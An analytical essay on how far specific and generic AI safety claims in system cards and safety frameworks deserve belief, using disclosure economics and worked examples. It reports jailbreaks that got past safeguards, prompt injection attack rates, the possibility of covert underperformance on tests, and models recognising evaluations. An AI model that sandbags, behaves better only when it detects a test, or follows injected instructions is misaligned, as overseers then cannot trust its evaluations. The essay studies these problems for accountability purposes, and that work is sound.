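# Specific and generic safety claims by AI developers: which are believed, and which deserve to be

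## What developers say about safety, and what makes a claim specific

Companies that build large AI models publish statements about each model's safety when they release it. The most detailed is usually the system card, which some developers call a model card. It reports the developer's tests, the risks the developer found and the safeguards it put in place. Safety statements include both general assurances and exact figures. A general assurance might be that a new model is the company's best aligned so far, where "aligned" means roughly that the model does what people intend and keeps within the limits they set. An exact figure might be the model's failure rate on a named test. People disagree about how much weight each kind of statement deserves, and readers may give either kind more or less weight than it deserves.

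Researchers introduced model cards in 2019 as short documents to accompany a trained model. *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models* (Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues) counts one page for OpenAI's GPT-3 card in 2020, 60 for its GPT-4 card in 2023 and more than 200 for Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6. The cards also came to cover the product around the model. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compares eight release documents from four developers and argues that such documents now serve as public justifications for releasing a model, even though most of the decisive evidence stays inside the company.

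### From headline to risk judgement

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, with safety claims at four levels of detail. The briefest are on the launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which introduces "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and further down calls it "our most aligned model". The next level is a summary, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which has seven numbered points. Most compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in words such as "significantly more robust" and "better aligned", and only one gives a test result in figures. In the fifth, OpenAI concedes that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's.

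OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains both the tables and the last layer, the risk judgement. Under its own risk policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates Astra's capability "Critical" in cybersecurity, "High" in biology and chemistry, and below "High" in improving AI systems. Its leadership then determined, drawing on an internal report, that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. OpenAI has published a summary of that report.

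In the card, OpenAI gives a table of how often Astra did something harmful or unauthorized while operating a computer. The overview shortens this to a statement that Astra is "significantly less likely" than Sol to take such actions, and the headline shortens it further to "most aligned". Samadi calls this compression and cites OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose scorecard showed a "medium" overall risk because one domain, persuasion, scored medium. A reader may well remember the label and forget the task design and threshold that produced it.

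Caveats also get lost in summaries. The card opens with the same seven points as the separate overview page, but the overview omits the last sentence of the point on alignment, which directs readers to the limits of the tests, including "evaluation awareness", a model's recognition that it is being tested.

Other developers spread the layers across several documents. Google DeepMind stated briefly in its Gemini 3 Pro model card that the model had reached none of the company's Critical Capability Levels. Samadi points out that the definitions needed to understand this statement are in another report.

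### Specific, precise, checkable

A *generic claim* asserts safety or quality without giving a measure, test or comparison. "Astra excels at exercising care", from the launch page, is a clear example. A *specific claim* states what the developer measured, on what, under which conditions and with what result. Many claims fall between the two. "Better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" gives a comparison but no measure. "Our most aligned model" implies a comparison with every earlier OpenAI model but names none of them.

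*Precision* is how finely someone states a number, and people easily confuse it with specificity. "3.4%" is precise, but a reader learns almost nothing from it on its own. The one numerical point in the safety overview is that Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This claim is specific even though its numbers are rounded, because it includes the setting, the sample size, the comparison and the result.

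Precision also differs from accuracy, which is closeness to the truth. On September 22 OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a public test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. The card now lists 64.7 for the professional version of the test, while the launch page lists 63.4%, both to one decimal place.

A *checkable claim* is one that somebody outside the company could show to be false with the access they have. A claim can have this property with or without the others. The rate of misaligned outcomes on OpenAI's internal computer-use test is exact, but nobody outside can rerun the test without the tasks. OpenAI also states on the launch page that Astra will refuse to create proof-of-concept exploits, which are working demonstrations of an attack on a software flaw. That claim contains no number, but any customer with access can ask the model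 for such an exploit, and a handful of compliant answers to plain requests would refute it.

Whether a claim can be checked depends on who is reading it and when. On launch day only a limited set of organizations had Astra, so few people could have tried the exploit request. OpenAI also planned to loosen the restriction within weeks for users in a special access programme. A claim can be both exact and checkable, as the HealthBench score is, because the test is public and the model is on sale.

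### The 3.4% figure

The figure that best matches the "most aligned" headline comes from tests in which Astra operates workplace tools for messaging, email, web browsing, project management and sales. OpenAI made the tasks adversarial, with ambiguous instructions, look-alike resources and complicated permissions, but every task could be completed safely. Sol produced a misaligned outcome, such as an unauthorized purchase, a data leak or a destructive action, in 18.8% of cases, and Astra did so in 3.4%.

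Those rates describe the bare model. Users get a version with a confirmation policy, a set of instructions telling the model when to stop and ask for approval. With the policy, Sol's rate was 8.0% and Astra's was 3.0%. Users would therefore notice a much smaller improvement than the bare-model row shows, mostly because the policy had already removed more than half of Sol's failures.

To use a figure like this, a reader needs to know at least six things.

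| What a reader needs | What OpenAI published for this test |
|---|---|
| Test content | A description of the setting and the kinds of failure, without the tasks themselves |
| Number of trials | Nothing |
| Conditions | Results with and without the confirmation policy; no reasoning effort (how long the model may think), which OpenAI does give for several neighbouring tests |
| Comparison model | Sol and two smaller models, with a general warning that figures for older models may come from later versions of them |
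| Uncertainty | No interval or margin of error |
| Who ran it | OpenAI; it does not state whether people or another model graded the outcomes |

The missing number of trials matters little for the main comparison, as a rough calculation shows. The table lists a rate of 0.2% for Sol circumventing restrictions with the policy on. If the entries are plain shares of test runs, a rate that rounds to 0.2% requires at least 400 runs. If Astra's overall figure also comes from about 400 runs, 3.4% is about 14 bad outcomes, and the usual 95% interval is about 2% to 5.6% (wider if OpenAI ran the same tasks repeatedly). Sol's 18.8% is far outside that range, so chance is a poor explanation for the drop.

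OpenAI writes that the confirmation policy reduced the rate further, and Astra's fell from 3.4% to 3.0%. By the same calculation, chance could easily produce a gap of that size in 400 runs but would be unlikely to in 50,000. Astra's rate of data leaks rose slightly with the policy on, from 4.3% to 4.5%. Without the number of trials, a reader can't tell whether either change is meaningful.

The missing tasks are a more serious gap. OpenAI chose situations likely to go wrong, so the 3.4% figure does not estimate how often Astra misbehaves in ordinary use. Without the tasks, outsiders also cannot judge how closely the test resembles Astra's training. OpenAI trained the model to take care over consequential actions and to follow the confirmation policy. It says it built two neighbouring tests after training had finished, but does not say so for this one. A large improvement on tasks close to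 the training material would be weaker evidence of general good behaviour than the same improvement on unfamiliar tasks.

The launch page has a different pair of numbers. In its alignment table, OpenAI gives 22.0% for Sol and 2.4% for Astra on an "internal computer use safety benchmark". According to a footnote, tests across several companies' models used a simpler harness (the software and settings around a model during a test), and OpenAI's more complex production setup can yield different error rates. OpenAI also has a safeguard called Auto-review, in which a second model vets risky commands. With it switched on, the figures fall to 4.3% and 1.8%.

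| Setup | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Sol's rate divided by Astra's |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card, bare model | 18.8% | 3.4% | 5.5 |
| System card, with confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% | 2.7 |
| Launch page, simpler harness | 22.0% | 2.4% | 9.2 |
| Launch page, with Auto-review | 4.3% | 1.8% | 2.4 |

All four rows can be true, and Astra does better in each, which matters. But the improvement ranges from about twofold to ninefold depending on the setup, and it is smallest in the two rows that include protections OpenAI gives its users. A figure quoted to one decimal place could therefore be chosen either to impress or to inform.

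OpenAI does publish fuller detail elsewhere in the same card. The coding simulation covered 54,218 tasks, and an automated monitor flagged Astra 34 times for serious misbehaviour and Sol 73 times. For jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model out of refusing, OpenAI gives 95% intervals. Astra refused 97.3% of high-risk biology prompts (95.6 to 98.7) and Sol refused 5.8% (3.6 to 8.1). The most useful detail there may be OpenAI's explanation that it expected Sol's low score because the attack prompts were designed to break earlier models. Someone who saw only the percentages and intervals would badly overestimate how unsafe Sol is in normal use.

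### Five types of safety claim

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) sorts safety claims into five types and lists the test materials an outsider would need to evaluate each type. NeurIPS is a leading machine-learning conference.

| Type of claim | Example | Artefacts needed | What developers typically leave out |
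|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness evaluation | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts on a named benchmark | Prompts, judging protocol, model version, scoring rubric | Prompts, instructions to raters, reason for the threshold |
| Alignment reduction | Training on human feedback cut toxic outputs by 80% against the base model | Training configuration, reward model, evaluation pipeline, base model | Reward model and pipeline |
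| Red-team summary | Outside attackers found no added help towards mass-casualty weapons above a threshold | Protocol, the threshold and the reason for it, scope of the tests | Protocol and reason for the threshold |
| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of jailbreak variants | Jailbreak prompts, the written principles used in training, rubric, model version | Jailbreak prompts and rubric |
| Risk-card summary | The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | Scope, method, raters' qualifications, scoring criteria | A clear method, and access for independent testers |

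Astra's 3.4% fits best under harmlessness evaluation, though not perfectly, because the test concerns actions more than refusals. OpenAI supplied one of the four artefacts on that row, the model's name.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also separate descriptive claims (the model scores X on a test) from normative ones (the model is safe enough to release). They argue that disclosure gets worse as the stakes rise, so the most consequential claims are the hardest to reproduce. Theirs is a position paper, and the last column of the table gives their judgement of common practice, not a count. The distinction is still useful. "3.4% on our test" is a descriptive claim, while OpenAI's determination that its safeguards are sufficient for launch is a normative one that no single table in the card could establish. Where public disclosure would help attackers, the researchers propose confidential review,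 and weaker claims where even that is impossible.

Khuu and colleagues had two annotators identify the claims in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card and match each to the requirement it seemed to address, with a third expert helping to settle disagreements. They found 74 claims and 22 requirements, though OpenAI had not stated any of the requirements explicitly. Twenty-nine claims concerned biological and chemical risk, while only one supported the requirement that the model be fair. On emotional dependence, OpenAI described research it planned to do but made no measurable claim about the model's behaviour. Detail within a card can be uneven, so a long document full of figures may still be vague on the point a particular reader cares about.

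### Who reads the claims

Readers want different things from these documents. Users mostly want to know whether they can rely on the product. Technical readers, including developers who build on the model, auditors and safety researchers, want to know what a test measured and whether they could repeat it. Investors and corporate buyers weigh safety along with performance and price. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026), a market analyst's note published a day after the launch, set Astra's benchmark wins beside its decline in monitorability. Regulators may treat a claim as evidence of compliance, or as a promise to hold the company to. Many people now learn what the documents say from AI systems, which they ask to summarise texts too long to read.

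Journalists also relay developers' claims, and can drop small words when they do. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, contrasted the "most intelligent and aligned" headline with OpenAI's admission that if Astra were to covertly underperform on tests, "we would likely be unable to catch it". In the current card, that sentence ends with "reliably", which makes the claim noticeably milder. Either the journalist cut the word or OpenAI added it later.

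There are four competing views on how these readers should treat the two kinds of claim. The first is that specific claims deserve more trust, because a company that makes a measurable statement can be proved wrong. Sceptics reply that exact figures can mislead more than vague praise does, because they lend authority to a test that the developer designed, ran and chose to report. Others think the wording matters less than whether somebody independent has checked, as outside bodies did for parts of Astra's testing. The fourth view is that general praise does little harm because readers already give it less weight than its literal meaning calls for. The legal doctrine of puffery rests on that assumption.

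The last view and part of the second are claims about how people read. Most of the relevant evidence comes from advertising, investing, negotiation and science communication. The people in those experiments judged things like product claims and price offers, which are shorter and more familiar than a system card.

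## The case for trusting specific claims more

People who give specific claims more weight argue that a company risks more by making a false claim when the claim is specific. Suppose OpenAI published a misaligned-outcome rate of 3.4% when the true rate on that test was 15%. An employee, an auditor or a researcher with access to the tasks could show that the company had made an error or lied. If OpenAI calls a model its "most aligned" and the model later behaves badly, the company can still defend the phrase, because nobody settled beforehand what would count against it.

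So a developer with something to hide risks getting caught if it publishes a specific figure, but not if it uses a generic phrase. A developer with good results runs much less risk and is likely to publish figures more often, so a published figure should raise a reader's confidence that the model is safe. This reasoning assumes only that AI companies dislike getting caught, not that they are honest.

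The theory behind this dates from the early 1980s, when economists built one set of models for statements nobody can check and another for statements that cannot be false. AI safety claims fall somewhere in between.

### What an uncheckable statement can convey

In a cheap-talk model, a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't sends a message, and the receiver then makes a decision that affects them both. The sender can send any message without penalty, and the receiver can't verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when the two sides want somewhat different things, the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

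For example, suppose a model's true safety lies anywhere from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and only the developer knows the value. Readers want to estimate it correctly, while the developer wants their estimate to be 10 points too high. Each side is unhappier the further the estimate is from its target. The developer can't credibly announce "72", because a developer whose model is at 62 would want readers to believe 72 and would announce the same number.

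Developers can credibly use two messages, "below 30" and "above 30". Readers estimate 15 after the low message and 65 after the high one, the midpoints of the two ranges. A developer whose model is at exactly 30 wants an estimate of 40, which is 25 points from both, so it has no preference. Developers above 30 prefer the high message and those below 30 prefer the low one, so nobody has a reason to lie. But readers learn from the high message only that the model isn't in the bottom 30% of the scale. If developers want the estimate to be 25 or more points too high, even these two messages stop being credible and readers learn nothing.

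Cheap talk is therefore not always empty. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a message can reveal everything when sender and receiver have the same interests, but conveys nothing when their interests are directly opposed. An AI developer shares its customers' interest in avoiding a disaster, but not their interest in hearing about every doubt in launch week. On this theory, a general assurance might at best separate terrible models from the rest. Even that would require some developers to admit that their models are terrible, and it's hard to imagine one doing so on a launch page.

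### How silence becomes bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, started the literature on the opposite case, verifiable disclosure, in which the sender can withhold information but can't lie about it. Publishing only good results doesn't help a seller if buyers think about why it is silent about the rest.

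Suppose every developer has run the same safety test, which gives a grade from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and each grade is equally common. Each developer either publishes its true grade or says nothing, and it publishes only if the grade is higher than readers would otherwise assume.

| What readers assume about a silent developer | Who now gains by publishing | Who stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 3, the average of all grades | Developers with a 4 or 5 | Those with 1, 2 or 3 |
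| 2, the average of grades 1 to 3 | Developers with a 3 | Those with 1 or 2 |
| 1.5, the average of grades 1 and 2 | Developers with a 2 | Those with 1 |
| 1 | Nobody | Those with 1 |

At each step, the silent developers with the best results publish them so that readers don't group them with the rest, and readers then think worse of those who remain silent. Economists call this unravelling. In Milgrom's version, buyers expect that anything a salesman withholds about his product is unfavourable. By the same reasoning, a reader of system cards would do well to assume that a missing result is a bad one.

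That advice can be too harsh. A reader who followed the rule would assume that OpenAI's 3.4% figure, published without the number of trials, came from a tiny sample, although other entries in the same table suggest otherwise. The rule also works only if readers know that the developer has the information and could publish it at no cost. If testing and reporting are expensive, as *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2009) allows, a developer may report nothing because it never ran the test.

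Some AI results are also dangerous to publish, such as the details of a test on biological weapons. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that researchers list each safety claim in a paper, along with the material needed to evaluate it, and explain why they could not share any of it. This would make silence easier to interpret.

### A worked example

Suppose a reader thinks a newly released model has a 50% chance of being safe, so that of 200 releases they would expect 100 safe models and 100 unsafe ones. Suppose they also know how often the developers in each group make each kind of claim. The shares below are invented, but the arithmetic would work the same way with real ones.

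| Claim | Made for safe models | Made for unsafe models | Chance the model is safe if the claim appears | Chance the model is safe if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assurance | 95 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 95 / (95 + 90) = 51% | 5 / (5 + 10) = 33% |
| Specific claim | 60 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 60 / (60 + 10) = 86% | 40 / (40 + 90) = 31% |
| Specific claim, when half of unsafe developers can find a flattering figure | 60 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 60 / (60 + 50) = 55% | 40 / (40 + 50) = 44% |

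This is Bayes' rule, which in general form is

P(safe | claim) = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × u),

where p is the reader's belief beforehand, s is the share of safe developers who make the claim and u is the share of unsafe developers who make it. With p at 50% the formula reduces to s / (s + u), as in the table.

The general assurance barely moves the reader, from 50% to 51%, because nearly everyone gives it. This doesn't mean the assurance is false: 95 of the 185 developers who give it are right. The specific claim takes the reader to 86% because developers of safe models make it six times as often, and its absence takes the reader down to 31%. (The absence of a general assurance would also be alarming, but only 15 of the 200 developers omit it.)

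The third row shows the main weakness of this view. The unsafe developers in that row can make a specific claim without lying, by finding a true figure that makes the model look good, such as its score on a test where it happens to do well. If half of them can do this, the specific claim raises the reader's confidence that the model is safe only to 55%. If about 57 in 100 can, the claim is no more informative than the general assurance, however exact the figure is. A claim is therefore informative to the extent that it is harder for the developer of an unsafe model to make than for the developer of a safe one, and specificity helps only insofar as it adds to that difference.

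### Detection, penalty and attentive readers

Specific claims are harder for developers with bad results to make only if someone has a fair chance of detecting a false claim and the developer suffers when it is caught. Readers also have to notice when a claim is missing, because otherwise a developer with bad results can just keep quiet.

Whether a false claim pays depends on both the chance of detection and the penalty. Suppose a false figure would bring in an extra $10 million in sales and has a one-in-five chance of being exposed. The lie pays unless exposure costs the developer more than $50 million in fines, lost contracts and lost trust. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes verifiable disclosure and cheap talk as the two ends of a continuum. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, shows that as the cost of misreporting shrinks,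 his model comes arbitrarily close to pure cheap talk. A percentage that nobody can check, from a company that nobody would punish, is also close to cheap talk.

By this logic, OpenAI is more likely to be caught if it breaks its promise that GPT-6 Astra will refuse to write working exploits than if its 3.4% figure is false. Customers can discover a broken promise themselves, while exposing a false figure would depend mostly on people inside the company.

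Laboratory experiments can test whether readers notice omissions. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had senders with private information choose whether to disclose it to receivers. Unravelling theory predicts that almost all senders will disclose. Instead, senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been shown. The senders' beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average, and those who withheld more acted in line with those beliefs.

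In the worked example, a reader who ignores missing claims still gives a model with no specific claim a 50% chance of being safe, although only 40 of those 130 models are safe. On average, this reader gives unsafe models about a 54% chance of being safe, compared with about 36% for a reader who notices missing claims. That is worse than the 50% the reader would have given without reading any claims. Specific claims therefore help readers only if they also take missing claims into account.

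Jin and colleagues found the excess trust where receivers lacked repeated feedback, so experience may correct it. But people who read system cards rarely learn what a withheld result was, and the next model usually arrives with different tests. The experiment also used a deliberately simple game, in which receivers could easily tell that something was undisclosed. In a 200-page document, readers need to know which results to expect before they can notice that one is missing. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure concludes that policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence". A standard list of expected results would give readers of system cards much of that help.

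The AI industry also doesn't look like a market in which disclosure has unravelled. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gave developers an average score of 40 out of 100. Six large developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, scored zero in the index for disclosing information about the model itself. If readers treated silence as the worst possible news, companies like these would have a strong reason to disclose more. They may be silent for other reasons, such as trade secrets or security, but then their silence is weak evidence of bad results.

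Researchers have also studied claims that cannot be checked in the laboratory. Blume, Lai and Lim's survey of this work, *Strategic Information Transmission* (2017), describes the usual set-up, in which players with private information may send messages before others decide, and the messages have no direct effect on anyone's payoff. In one well-known experiment, Cai and Wang's *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2006), senders revealed more of the truth, and receivers relied more on the messages, than the theory predicts.

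If people are more truthful than they need to be, as this result suggests, some extra trust in them is reasonable, and a sincere general assurance could be worth more than the 51% in the example. But the senders were individuals playing for small sums, and a launch page comes from a company with a great deal of money at stake, so it would be risky to count on the same honesty there. The result also suggests that people don't automatically treat uncheckable statements as suspiciously as they should according to the theory.

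### Safety frameworks

The view applies to promises as well as test results. Most large AI developers have published a safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, that sets out how the company will identify catastrophic risks and what it will do about them. A promise such as "we will pause if the model reaches this score" is specific enough that outsiders could later see if the company broke it, whereas "we may consider pausing" is nearly impossible to break.

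*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) is the most detailed test of how much these documents commit companies to. It scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. Its main criticism was that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do, judge whether its plans are adequate or tell whether it has kept its word.

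Much of the vagueness is in the thresholds. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for stating numerical levels of capability that would trigger action, and many relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". None gave a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. OpenAI defined severe harm fairly concretely, as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but it didn't state what probability of such harm it would accept. Without that probability, outsiders can't tell whether a release was within OpenAI's limits.

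Some companies have also become less specific over time. Google DeepMind once defined a threshold for AI-driven research as "substantially accelerating" progress, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The next version kept the phrase but compared progress only with "historical rates". An outsider with good data could have argued that a 2.3-fold speed-up crossed the old threshold, but couldn't make an equivalent argument about the new one.

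xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company dropped from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, which it had released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. A reader who treats silence as bad news would find that telling. Stelling and colleagues are more cautious. They point out that a company may revise a threshold because it was badly calibrated, and that its internal practice may not change when its public wording does. But xAI gave outsiders little help in telling these explanations apart.

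The Grok 4 release also shows a specific promise partly working. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results, so when it released the model without a model card, outsiders could see the breach at once. It is less clear what they could do about it. California now allows fines for developers that break their own frameworks, but such fines could backfire. If only specific promises carry liability, the safest legal course for a company is to make fewer of them, unless customers and regulators penalise vagueness too.

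The scores are limited evidence about safety because Stelling and colleagues assessed only documents. A careless company with a detailed framework would outscore a careful one with a thin framework. They also marked down discretionary wording by design, so the link between vague language and low scores is partly built into the method. They work at SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, the company in third place. The Anthropic score is for a version of its policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

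Their results also give a reason to be cautious about trusting detailed promises. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from outside the five companies they count as leading in capability. Smaller developers may write better policies, but the researchers note that such companies may also face less pressure to carry them out. A company can easily promise a strict threshold if its models are nowhere near it, so a promise that would seriously constrain one company can have little effect on another.

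### When vague wording is honest

The best defense of vague wording is that a developer may be vague because nobody yet knows how to be exact. Stelling and colleagues take this possibility seriously, and their data allow a rough test of it. For each area they calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice found among the 12 companies.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
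|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The ceiling, meaning the score for the industry's best practices combined, is high for governance, which includes risk committees and audits. Banks and nuclear operators have had these arrangements for decades, and at least one AI company has written down a good version of most of them, so a company has few excuses for remaining vague about them. For risk analysis, which includes setting a tolerable level of risk and measuring against it, the ceiling is only 39%. The researchers suggest that the necessary methods may not exist yet. They see a similar contrast between protecting a model from theft, where companies can borrow from established cybersecurity practice and the ceiling is 74%, and preventing its misuse after release, where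 it is 40%.

Suppose, in the worked example, that a measure is so new that only 6 of 100 safe developers and 1 of 100 unsafe ones can make a specific claim about it. If a developer makes the claim, the probability that it is safe is still 86%. If it doesn't, the probability falls only from 50% to 49%, because almost no developer could have made the claim. The absence of a specific claim therefore counts against a developer only when making one was a realistic option.

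Flexibility can be valuable, since a company that fixes a threshold too early may focus on staying under it and neglect the risk itself. Stelling and colleagues accept that loose wording may suit a framework meant to help a company learn. They object to it mainly where outsiders, including legislators, treat the framework as a commitment the company must keep.

Readers can't see a developer's motives, but they can see whether it admits to being vague and explains why. Google DeepMind called its thresholds for misalignment "exploratory" and declined to attach criteria for acceptable risk to them. It received a low mark for this, yet the admission is more informative than a confident adjective would be. Anthropic published its reasons at length when it removed its promise to pause unilaterally, which at least gave critics reasoning to dispute. Demanding a number in such cases may not help,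 because a developer without a good measure of the risk can usually find an exact figure for something else.

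## The case that exact figures can mislead

People who distrust exact figures can accept most of the previous argument but reject the premise that a developer with bad results will struggle to produce a good-looking number. Anyone who reads "our most aligned model" knows that the seller is giving an opinion, but someone who reads "0.1%" may well assume that the test measured the right thing, that the setup resembled real use, that the questions were sound and that the developer would have reported a bad result just as prominently. The number doesn't show whether any of these assumptions is true. The developer made a choice at each of these points, and even if every choice was defensible and every published figure was true, readers could still end up more confident than the evidence warrants.

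How far readers make these assumptions is an empirical question, but there is good evidence that the choices matter. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by Chouldechova and colleagues (2025) on attack success rates, which measure how often attempts to make a model misbehave succeed. Published comparisons of these rates often compare unlike things, and many of the reported differences come from how researchers measured, not from how good the attacks were.

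Many of the best recent examples are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which runs to more than 300 pages. Both are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards and gave Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, to a small number of vetted partners. Critics can find so many examples in the card partly because it is unusually candid.

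### Choosing what to count

In the card's executive summary, Anthropic calls breaking its cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Several figures support this. By June 5, participants in a public bug bounty for jailbreaks had made about 100,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks most or all hacking tasks. An outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on Fable 5, and the model complied with 0% of single harmful requests.

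The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, got a different result. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking. About two days later, they had extended it to some multi-step attacks, though they couldn't reliably get complete ones. AISI cautions that the time this took doesn't measure how robust the safeguards are. Still, AISI and the partner both tested the launch version, and they used different methods: the partner counted responses to known attacks, while AISI's testers developed their own.

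The 100,000 attempts are also weaker evidence than they look. Participants attacked a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, behind similar safeguards. They had no API access, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic lists these limits, but they are much less memorable than the number.

Anthropic's tests on suicide and self-harm show how far apart two reasonable measures can be. Fable 5 responded harmlessly to 99.34% of single messages that suggested a risk, but behaved appropriately throughout only 58% of longer simulated conversations. The second figure rose to 96% with the system prompt (standing instructions) from Anthropic's own chat app. A developer could truthfully quote any of the three. The 96% matters to somebody using the app, but a company building a counselling tool on the model without that prompt needs to know about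 the 58%.

The number of attempts matters too. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as an email or web page, hoping the agent will obey them. Gray Swan, a security company, tested three Claude models against a fixed set of these attacks.

| Model | Chance of success in 1 attempt | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
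| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.1% | 4.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.1% | 6.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.1% | 9.6% |

The models look identical in the first column, but the second shows a twofold difference. Which column matters depends on how many tries a real attacker gets, and an attacker who plants text on a popular web page might get a great many.

Two measures from the same test can move in opposite directions. In a coding environment, extra safeguards reduced the share of successful attacks on Mythos 5 from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. Anthropic reports that the rise is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which seems right. A less careful company could have reported only the improvement.

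### Setup, test items and scoring

Those cases all concern safety, but the most striking example of a harness effect concerns capability. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like reasoning puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% on one that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. Both scores are genuine, but the lower one is the fairer basis for comparing developers, while the higher one may be a better guide to what customers can achieve with OpenAI's tools.

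For safety tests, the equivalent of the harness is often a system prompt or a filter, as in the jump from 58% to 96%. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) points out that if a document emphasises only the results with protections switched on, readers may credit the model with safety that comes from the system around it. They would then be wrong about what happens when a customer builds on the model without them.

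In its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI shows performance as a curve across levels of reasoning effort instead of giving a single score. This makes it harder to pick out the most flattering level, but it is only a partial remedy because the curve doesn't cover settings other than reasoning effort.

Some figures are wrong because the test contains mistakes. SWE-bench Verified is a capability test in which models try to fix real software bugs. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the test. At least 59.4% of those, about 82 problems or 16% of the test, had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions. Those problems alone could easily account for a gap of a few points between two high scores. OpenAI's audit of a related test, SWE-bench Pro, also found faulty items.

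Safety tests have faulty items as well. In the card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI flags a score of 0.868 on hateful content, where 1 is perfect. It investigated and found that the low score came from requests to translate text containing disallowed content. OpenAI's policies allow such translation, so the figure made the model look less safe than it was. Readers can't check this explanation without the prompts.

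Scoring rules can change a result even more. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Time horizon measures capability, although people often use it to think about risk. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on the scoring rule. METR described the figures as not robust, but "71 hours" reported alone would have looked like an ordinary measurement.

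In a milder safety example, Fable 5 refused more often than other recent models on Anthropic's test of political even-handedness. Anthropic found that most of these refusals were partial answers, such as a short outline with counterarguments instead of the one-sided essay the user requested. Whether a partial answer counts as a refusal is debatable, and a different rule for counting refusals might have removed much of the increase.

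Developers also change their tests between releases. For the June card, Anthropic replaced some of its prompts about violence and switched the model that grades one of its coding-agent tests. It warns that scores for older models may therefore differ from those it published earlier. A reader who compared the figure in last year's card with this year's could see a trend that isn't there.

### When a model recognises the test

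A model may behave differently in tests than in ordinary use, contrary to the assumption made so far. AISI showed Mythos 5 real usage data alongside synthetic reproductions and asked it to tell them apart. Mythos 5 was right 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Opus 4.8 scored 78%, Mythos Preview 72% and Opus 4.7 60%.

Other figures from the same tests look far more reassuring. When AISI didn't raise the subject, Mythos 5 never mentioned the possibility of a test in one evaluation and mentioned it 1.3% of the time in another. AISI attributes this mainly to new methods for making the tests realistic, but adds that a model may be able to act on a suspicion without voicing it. A developer that published only the 1.3% would accurately report how often the model mentions the possibility of a test, but would tell readers very little about whether it can recognise one.

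If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its safety scores will make it look safer than it is. More trials would only measure the wrong rate more precisely. Anthropic has some evidence that the effect isn't large in Mythos 5. Its researchers altered the model's internal activity to make it less aware of being tested, and its behaviour didn't change dramatically. They infer that such awareness probably isn't masking egregious misbehaviour in the kinds of situation they tested. But they also found that the model sometimes reasons internally about being graded and almost never writes this down, and that different ways of measuring test awareness gave inconsistent results.

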